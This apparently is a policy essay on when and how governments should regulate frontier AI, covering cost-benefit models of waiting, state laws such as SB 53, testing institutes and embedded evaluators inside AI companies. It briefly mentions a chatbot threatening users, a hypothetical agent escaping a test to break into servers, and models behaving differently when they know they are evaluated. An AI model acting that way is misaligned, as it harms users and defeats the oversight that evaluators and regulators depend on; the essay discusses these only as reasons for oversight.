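*Law Proofing the Future* argues more broadly for relying on judges and on general law, such as the law of fraud, contracts and injuries. Judges decide after hearing a real dispute, so they don't have to predict how a technology will develop. A legislature has to make that prediction, and it can't gather all the local knowledge it would need. According to the article, new laws are sometimes sensible but should be "rare, modest, and general".

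One of its case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. The Act also made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, and prosecutors used this vague phrase against people who had broken a website's terms of use or misused a database at work. The Supreme Court did not narrow the phrase's meaning until 2021.

Courts have weaknesses too. Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work well when companies understand a risk better than officials do, which is usually true of AI, but badly when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or when victims would struggle to prove who was responsible. For example, a start-up whose model helped someone cause an epidemic would go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims.

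Relying on courts also leaves companies uncertain, and general law can discourage innovation much as a new statute can. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

### Early laws that misfired

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on public roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the rules for heavy steam engines but kept a version of them until 1896, by which time they were hindering the first motor cars. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats the British laws and the failed steamboat law of 1838 as warnings for AI.

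Its main subject is SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and also cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds were roughly equal in 2024, but one projection had the cost of 10²⁶ operations falling from about $155 million that year to $31 million in 2029. At the 2029 price, a developer could have used more than three times as many operations before the law applied. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold.

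SB 1047 never took effect, so these are predictions about how it would have failed. The predicted failures are partly due to lobbying. An early draft covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. The article still recommends regulation, in the form of central oversight by experts who can adapt the rules.

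Early laws can also favour whichever company arrives first. Chander (2017), in *Future-Proofing Law*, describes how five American states legalised delivery robots on pavements after lobbying by a start-up called Starship. Its robot weighed about 40 pounds, and one Wisconsin legislator apparently doubled that to set a limit of 80 pounds. A competitor's robot weighed slightly more than 80 pounds, too heavy for most of the new laws. Virginia's limit of 50 pounds excluded another competitor. Callander predicts this kind of lock-in for AI. Without these laws, however, some places might have banned all delivery robots.

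Costs can have the same effect. *Law Proofing the Future* mentions a 2024 Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a smaller platform, stopped operating in the state. Mastodon, also one of the smaller platforms, said it didn't have the means to comply.

In Britain, California and the robot states, legislators put exact numbers into the law, and usually nobody else had the power to change them. That is a good reason to keep speeds, weights and dollar amounts out of an early AI statute, but a weaker reason not to create a regulator, because a regulator with the right powers could update the numbers without another vote.

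### Costs and damage that nobody can undo

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) identifies two kinds of irreversibility that affect when to regulate. A power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke later proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and cutting emissions later won't bring back an extinct species, which is a reason to act early.

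Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a policy once its expected benefits exceed its costs. In Pindyck's basic model, the harm done by each ton of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and the government should wait until the benefits exceed the costs by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. With r at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the benefits should be twice the costs. If σ doubles to 40 per cent, they should be 3.7 times the costs.

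Uncertainty favours waiting in this model because acting commits society to the whole cost of the policy, while waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. Lasting damage lowers the threshold for action. In another of Pindyck's examples, the government should act when pollution reaches 13 million tons if 2 per cent of it disappears naturally each year, but at less than 7 million tons if none does. More uncertainty raises the threshold in both cases. Pindyck acknowledges that this result depends on policies being hard to reverse, and that it may be extreme to assume none of their costs can be recovered.

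Regulating AI early and waiting can both have effects that are hard to reverse. Companies can't recover what they spend on complying with an early law, and the veto players who can delay a law can also delay its repeal. If regulators wait, developers may publish model weights, which nobody can then recall. The risk of waiting depends largely on the type of harm. An employer can switch off a biased hiring tool, but nobody could undo the deaths from a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

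Pindyck also assumes that a government can act as soon as it decides to. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange dropped a similar assumption about companies in *Investment Lags* (1996). If a project takes years to build and the company can abandon it partway, more uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner, so that the company is ready if conditions turn out well. A government that needs years to build a regulator has a similar reason to begin before it is sure it will need one.

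Whether to regulate early also depends on how quickly people learn about the risks. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of climate policy, where waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action has an advantage if scientists learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. AI looks closer to the second case, because evidence about its risks emerges slowly while the systems change quickly.

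### How the lag can decide the answer

Suppose it costs 10 to regulate a new technology, and there is a probability of 0.2 that the technology is harmful. If it is, it does 15 of damage a year until a regulator is working. A government that regulates now pays 10 whatever happens, and we can assume its regulator is ready in time to prevent all the damage. A government that waits pays nothing if the technology is safe. If the technology is harmful, the government suffers L years of damage and then has to pay for regulation anyway. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

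0.2 × (15L + 10),

where L is the lag in years after the government discovers the harm.

| Lag after discovery | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Wait |
| 1 year | 5 | Wait |
| About 2.7 years | 10 | No difference |
| 4 years | 14 | Regulate now |
| 63 months, as in the EU | 17.75 | Regulate now |

The option to wait saves 8 if there is no lag but nothing if the lag is four years, and a government that waits despite a four-year lag loses 4 on average. Rinehart's comparison with finance therefore works only if the government can react quickly. An investor can exercise an option in an afternoon, but nearly four years passed between the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the US consumer finance bureau's first enforcement action.

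People who agree about the danger can still disagree about when to regulate, because the answer also depends on how long it takes to create a regulator. If it takes one year, regulating now is cheaper than waiting only if the probability of harm is above 40 per cent. If it takes four years, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. Someone who thinks the probability is 25 per cent should want to wait in a country that can create a regulator in a year, and to act now in one that needs four.

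The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Lost benefits.** If early regulation also kept useful products worth 5 off the market, regulating now would cost 15, and waiting would be slightly cheaper even with a four-year lag.
- **Badly designed rules.** Suppose an early rule has an even chance of failing completely, after which the government has to start again with the same four-year lag. Regulating now then costs 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 17, compared with 14 for waiting. The early rule would need at least a 71 per cent chance of working to be the better choice.
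- **Discounting.** If any harm would appear only in ten years, a discount rate of 5 per cent reduces the 14 to about 8.6, and waiting wins.
- **Harm too great to undo.** If a harmful technology also did permanent damage of more than 25 before anyone could respond, regulating now would be cheaper even with a one-year lag.

The first three mostly favour waiting, and the last favours acting. In the example, the damage also stays at 15 a year, although AI systems would become more capable during the wait.

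### Does using AI teach more than waiting?

Economists have built more detailed models of this choice. They use most of these models to study how quickly society should adopt a risky technology, assuming that a regulator already exists to control the pace.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Society learns about the danger simply as time passes. In the paper's example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 per cent by Bayes' rule. The best plan is therefore to adopt the new technology first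 in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and then in the others as confidence grows.

Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points above the old one's, but almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points above. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. The other is that with faster growth, more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, a technology that improves faster should instead be adopted faster.

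Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values for their model are very uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations. Real adoption is already far ahead of either schedule, as the model would predict when companies bear only part of the damage they cause. As one remedy, they consider letting companies use the technology freely in sectors where the possible damage is low and banning it in others until it looks safer. This could be better than no regulation, but someone would have to know which sectors have low possible damage.

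Gans changes the assumption about learning. If society discovers harms only by using AI, holding back delays the discovery. Suppose AI is worth 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it is harmful and does damage of 3 in each period it is used. Using it for one period is worth 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 on average, so without learning nobody should use it. But if using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, people can stop if it is, and gain another 1 if it is safe. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60, so full adoption in the first period is worthwhile.

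If people can't stop, they suffer a further net loss of 2 in the harmful case, and the total falls to −0.10. The best choice is then partial adoption, at about 46 per cent in the first period. That is enough for a reasonable chance of discovering the harm, but limits how much of it people are stuck with.

Gans compares this learning by doing with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without the public using AI. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

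| How society learns | If people can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, but possibly faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and waiting to find out from public use would be reckless. But they would have to observe real use to learn how ten years of AI homework help affects schools. Gans points out that AI could discourage students at first by making assessment harder, and later help them by providing personal tuition. This supports strict testing for the most dangerous capabilities and a more relaxed approach to ordinary, reversible uses.

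Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how fast a company can scale up a technology and adjusts the cap as it learns more. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result for any private information the company has and any gap between its interests and society's that the model allows. Slower scaling would also leave more time to build institutions. But only an existing regulator could run this policy, since a legislature that needs three years to pass a law can't keep adjusting a cap.

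Another argument for waiting is that stronger AI models will make safety research easier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that postponing research is worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and earlier findings would have become outdated. In one scenario, half of what researchers know still applies after each step up in capability, so only an eighth still applies after three steps. Even when postponing is worthwhile, it leaves people less protected from the dangers of the models built in the meantime.

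### Companies know more than the regulator

A government might wait for years and learn little, because the companies have most of the information. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) studies a regulator that has to decide whether to approve an innovation. An established company and its challengers compete in a market where the best new product will take all the sales. They all know how good their new products would be, but the regulator has only their advice.

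A challenger earns nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, even if its product is harmful. The regulator therefore can't learn anything about quality from its advice. The established company has existing profits to protect, so it never recommends an innovation worse than what it already sells, but it also stays silent about good innovations that would let a challenger take its place. Each company is equally likely to have the best new product, so with four challengers the established company wins only one time in five. A regulator that prohibits innovations unless persuaded otherwise would approve at most a fifth of them.

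A regulator that approves products by default lets harmful ones through, and everyone can see the results, but one that prohibits by default keeps good products off the market without the public ever finding out what it missed. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM radio, told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with AM and television. The regulator restricted FM, and the public waited well over a decade for better sound.

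The model applies to innovations that are hard to reverse and whose effects companies can't prove in advance. It excludes cases where lawsuits restrain companies or where small experiments are possible. A regulator that could test AI systems and inspect company records would therefore be in a better position than the regulator in the model. This is a reason to give regulators those powers early, because without them, waiting may not produce the information that would justify it.

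Newsom and several members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high can stop governments from collecting any. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and no law required one.

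They also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that industries can benefit from this argument, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. Their example of the space shuttle *Challenger* is more persuasive. It flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A run of safe AI releases could mislead a regulator in the same way, especially if each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

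### Creating a regulator early without strict rules

People on both sides often argue as if creating a regulator meant imposing strict rules at the same time. In 2016 the US Commerce Department asked for views on regulating household devices connected to the internet. Privacy campaigners wanted legal requirements immediately, while IBM advised the department to "Wait and see." Chander notes that supporters of all these approaches recognise the need to prepare.

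Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what companies may do, from process rules, which make them document and report what they are doing. A duty to register large models or report serious accidents is much less burdensome than a ban, and it produces the evidence needed to justify one. Some advocates of evidence-based policy take a position that could allow process rules on weaker evidence. A group of 17 researchers, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

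Rinehart gives another reason to start with the institution, perhaps unintentionally, by writing that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Somebody has to do the detecting, and for unreleased models that requires expert staff and access to the companies' systems. A likely objection from *Law Proofing the Future* is that the industry could still capture the new agency. That risk is serious, though an agency with few powers over the market would be less worth capturing.

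People who want AI to spread quickly could also gain from an early regulator. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Gans describes the ability to react quickly as insurance. He also discusses a proposal for licensed private regulators, which would compete for business while meeting government targets. The private assessors in the FRONTIER Act are somewhat similar to these regulators.

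Early choices also tend to last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, examined consumer products, energy and the early internet. It stresses the importance of early policy windows and of building safety into early designs. Requiring developers to keep safety records from the start is easier than reconstructing those records after an accident.

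In the earlier example, suppose that creating a regulator early, with few rules to enforce, costs 2 and cuts the lag after a discovery from four years to one. The expected cost is then 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 10 for imposing full regulation now and 14 for waiting with no regulator. An early regulator also makes bad rules less costly. An early rule with an even chance of failing cost 17 when the government needed four years to replace it. If an existing regulator could replace it in one year, the cost would be 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5.

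These savings depend on giving the regulator the legal power to write strict rules later. A testing institute without that power would shorten only the set-up lag. If the institute also costs 2 and reduces the lag from four years to three, the total is 2 + 0.2 × (45 + 10) = 13, only slightly better than doing nothing. But opponents of regulation are most likely to resist the power to write strict rules later, so a regulator that starts with few rules may not be much easier to agree on than one that starts with many.

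## What can shorten the delay?

Governments can act on AI within days or weeks if they use powers they already have, and within months if a minister creates a body without a new law. Neither method produces a regulator with powers designed for AI. State laws can last longer, as can clauses that let a regulator update its own rules, but both require some political agreement, which is scarce.

### Existing powers

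An agency that already has legal authority can skip the agreement lag and the set-up lag. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much of it and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The Garante moved faster in January 2025, when it ordered the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data two days after sending them its first questions.

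But the Garante could deal only with privacy. If ChatGPT had handled personal data properly but helped people build weapons, the Garante would have had no case.

The FTC's investigation of AI companies has a similar limit. It began in summer 2026, and in October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices. To prove a practice unfair, it must show a substantial injury to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, the FTC may not be able to act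 unless the developer misled customers about safety. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

Old, broad powers also let whoever controls an agency choose its targets. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this, although people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a related problem in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. Winter and Bullock think the government is abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries, but they would want it to have similar powers in a real emergency.

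### Testing institutes created without a new law

Britain's government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Neither institute needed a new law, so both opened while their legislatures were still in early discussions about AI. In autumn 2024, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

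Institutes like these shorten the recognition lag because officials learn from their own tests what models can do. The institutes can also train staff for a later regulator, but they can't make a developer hand over a model.

These institutes are also easy to redirect. In February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, ministers renamed the British one the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Both have survived a change of governing party, which is somewhat surprising because a minister could have closed either one. Britain has given its institute roughly ten times as much money as CAISI gets, according to Winter and Bullock.

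A rule that depends on an executive order can disappear when a new president revokes the order. Under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't oppose the basic idea. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department abandoned the proposal.

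### State laws

California enacted rules for frontier AI developers on its second attempt. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Since 1 January 2026, the largest frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These rules became enforceable 37 months after ChatGPT's release, seven months before the EU could fine the makers of general-purpose models.

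New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. They will be overseen by an office in the state's financial regulator, which would be the closest thing the United States has to a dedicated regulator of frontier AI.

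Supporters of a state bill have to win over different, and often fewer, veto players than they would in Congress. In both states, though, one governor's objections were enough to produce a much weaker law. Winter and Bullock say these laws mostly require companies to publish documents like those they were already producing voluntarily. California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks, so it would not protect an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming.

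States also generally lack the secure systems and specialist staff to handle the most sensitive information about models, which is why Winter and Bullock want the federal government to collect it. And Congress can override a state law.

### Letting the regulator update the rules

With delegated updating, the legislature passes a law once and lets a regulator change details such as thresholds. This doesn't speed up the first law, but it avoids repeating the agreement lag for every revision.

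Temporary emergency powers can shorten the delay, as they have in American drug law. Since 1984 the government has had an emergency power to ban a dangerous new drug temporarily, which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in 1991. Chemists kept selling slightly altered versions of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, faster than officials could ban them one by one. In late December 2017 the Drug Enforcement Administration gave notice that it would temporarily ban the whole family of fentanyl-related substances, and the ban took effect on 6 February 2018. Congress extended it several times before making it permanent in July 2025. Some scientists complained that such a broad ban also covered harmless or useful molecules and made them harder to study.

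Winter and Bullock want a regulator to define "frontier model" for the same reason. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months after SB 1047's veto. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, far below the bill's cost threshold. This example is weaker than it looks, because the $6 million excludes earlier research and the run used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below SB 1047's computing threshold of 10²⁶. A regulator with the power to change both thresholds would still have had to notice the problem and choose better ones.

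The wording of a law greatly affects how far US courts let a regulator go. In *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case that ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a particular term. Suppose a law requires "developers of frontier models" to report accidents but doesn't define the phrase. If the regulator extends it to small models with dangerous abilities, a judge will decide independently whether that is the best reading. If the law instead tells the regulator to define frontier models by rule, considering their capabilities and training compute, the judge mainly decides whether the regulator stayed within those instructions and gave good reasons.

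Under *West Virginia v. EPA*, even this wording might not protect a rule that transformed the whole industry. But the Supreme Court still allows Congress to delegate some decisions. In June 2025, it voted six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* to uphold a law that lets the communications regulator decide how much to collect from telephone companies to subsidise service.

### Trigger clauses and sunset clauses

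A trigger clause takes effect only when a stated condition is met. It moves the political argument forward to a time when the strict rule may never apply. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever become dangerous gives up little by voting for one. A clause for frontier AI might read:

> If the testing institute certifies that any developer has a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of 40 hours or more, then starting 60 days after the certification, no developer may release a model that capable without a licence. The regulator may postpone this requirement once, by up to 90 days, and must publish its reasons. This section expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

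The first difficulty is telling when the condition is met. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, AI would reach 40 hours around September 2026 by the central estimate and February 2027 by the low one. By the high estimate, it had already passed 40 hours. A developer and its critics could each cite the same test to support their view, and the institute would probably end up in court.

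Models can also distort the measurement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave. An institute also can't certify a model it doesn't know about. Liu proposes triggers for robots that run on general AI models, along with standard public reporting of where the robots are working and which tasks they take over. An AI law would similarly need to require reporting of unreleased models.

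The second difficulty is that a legislature can cancel its own trigger. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut what Medicare paid doctors if spending grew too fast. Congress let one cut take effect in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Doctors were well organised, and the cuts would have hurt them immediately. AI companies would have the same incentive to lobby in the 60 days before licensing began.

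Triggers can work when the condition is obvious and the legislature still wants the result. Thirteen American states had passed laws to ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When it did in June 2022, some of the bans took effect the same day. But a court judgment is much easier to recognise than a level of AI capability.

The sample's last sentence is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents may accept a law more readily if it will expire. But the clause also lets them end the law by blocking its renewal, when they would otherwise need to pass a repeal. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorism. One senator objected to passing the bill quickly, the programme's authority lapsed on 28 July, and its inspectors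 lost their power to enforce the rules.

### Staff and information before strict rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, propose "radical optionality". Under this approach, a government avoids heavy regulation for now but spends heavily on its ability to regulate later. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows which rules AI will need, and that building a capable institution takes years. If they are right, a government that waits until the danger is plain will start too late. Their approach shortens the recognition and set-up lags, but leaves most of the agreement lag for later.

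Winter and Bullock would begin with transparency rules and reporting rules. Transparency rules, like those in SB 53, make companies publish documents that anyone can examine. Reporting rules send more sensitive material to a government office. Once both are working, the government could require outside audits. Winter and Bullock also want legal protection for employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would provide that protection.

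Hiring is probably the harder part, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest higher pay and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also want the EU to resist pressure to balance nationalities when it recruits.

Winter and Bullock concede that officials with new powers might look for reasons to use them, and they propose oversight by elected politicians to address this risk. They also leave emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them. This limit is sensible, but their institution might have to ask the legislature for new powers during a crisis.

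Winter and Bullock are less convincing about how much governments should commit. They want governments to put in almost unlimited money, effort and political capital, on the grounds that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify it. A rich country can probably find the money, but political capital is limited. If supporters use most of it to win funding for CAISI, they may have less left for a regulator. Winter and Bullock observe that nobody publicly opposes more testing, yet when they wrote in April 2026, bills to set up a federal testing programme had no serious chance of passing.

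### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Companies can give outside evaluators access faster than a legislature can act. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. On 5 November, less than two months after the promise, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

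Evaluators can shorten the recognition lag because they see models and research that outsiders can't. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from one evaluator, METR, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much is missing. A public inspector could have given the same evidence to a regulator in confidence.

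OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public and the government may not learn about those models any sooner than before.

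Other researchers have criticised the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned the pilot might not lead to a definite conclusion. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

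Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair. The arrangement can't replace a regulator because nobody can force OpenAI to keep the pledge. Funding is another weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field, so companies with a stake in the results may pay for much of the work.

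### Speed against durability

| Method | Speed | Legal force | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | Days to months | Strong, but only within the old law's scope | The powers last; priorities change with the agency's leaders |
| Testing institutes created by ministers | Months | None over developers | A later minister can redirect or close them |
| State laws | One to two years | Binding, with modest penalties so far | Good, unless Congress overrides them |
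| Delegated updating | Weeks in an emergency, often over a year otherwise | Binding | Good, if courts accept the delegation |
| Trigger clauses | Weeks after the condition is met | Binding | Poor if the result is unpopular with a strong lobby |
| Sunset clauses | May speed up the first law | Binding until they expire | Poor when renewal is easy to block |
| Early staff and reporting powers | Months by executive order, longer by law | Binding for reports, if a law requires them | Depends on annual budgets |
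| Evaluators inside companies | Weeks | Only what the contract provides | The company can narrow or end the arrangement |

The fastest methods mostly work without opponents' consent, which makes them easy to reverse. If a minister can create an institute alone, the next minister can abolish it. Powers that agencies already hold are a partial exception, because an earlier legislature has already negotiated them. A government in a hurry should therefore first check what its current agencies can lawfully do, and use bodies created by executive action to prepare for a law.

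### Do stopgaps help or hurt a permanent regulator?

Binding temporary measures probably build support for a permanent regulator, while voluntary ones may reduce the pressure to create one. The evidence comes mainly from industries other than AI.

The best evidence on voluntary measures is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019), which reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less likely to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. That is a reason to watch the AI accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The Senate's AI talks stalled the same day, but nothing suggests that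 the accord caused this. Official scrutiny continued after the accord, and a day later Ruberry (2026) reported the FTC's investigation in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

Evaluators can also increase demand for regulation by revealing something alarming. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic led some people in the field to call for new rules on AI systems that build better AI. But at least some of them, such as Alex Bores, already supported regulation, so these calls don't show that the findings changed anyone's mind.

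Companies have to obey state laws, which can give them a reason to support a federal one. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) argues that American carmakers came to support federal pollution standards in the 1960s because they feared stricter and inconsistent state standards. AI companies now have a similar reason to want a federal law, but they might prefer one that overrides state laws and demands little. Pressure from the states therefore makes a federal law more likely but doesn't ensure that it creates a strong regulator.

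Two older cases from biology suggest that a voluntary scheme is more likely to lead to a regulator when scientists still face the threat of a ban and the scheme is not presented as permanent. The American guidelines for recombinant DNA never led to a regulator, but Britain's voluntary authority for fertility clinics did. British scientists still faced a possible ban, and in 1989 the authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, partly to remind the government that a law was overdue. Parliament passed one the next year.
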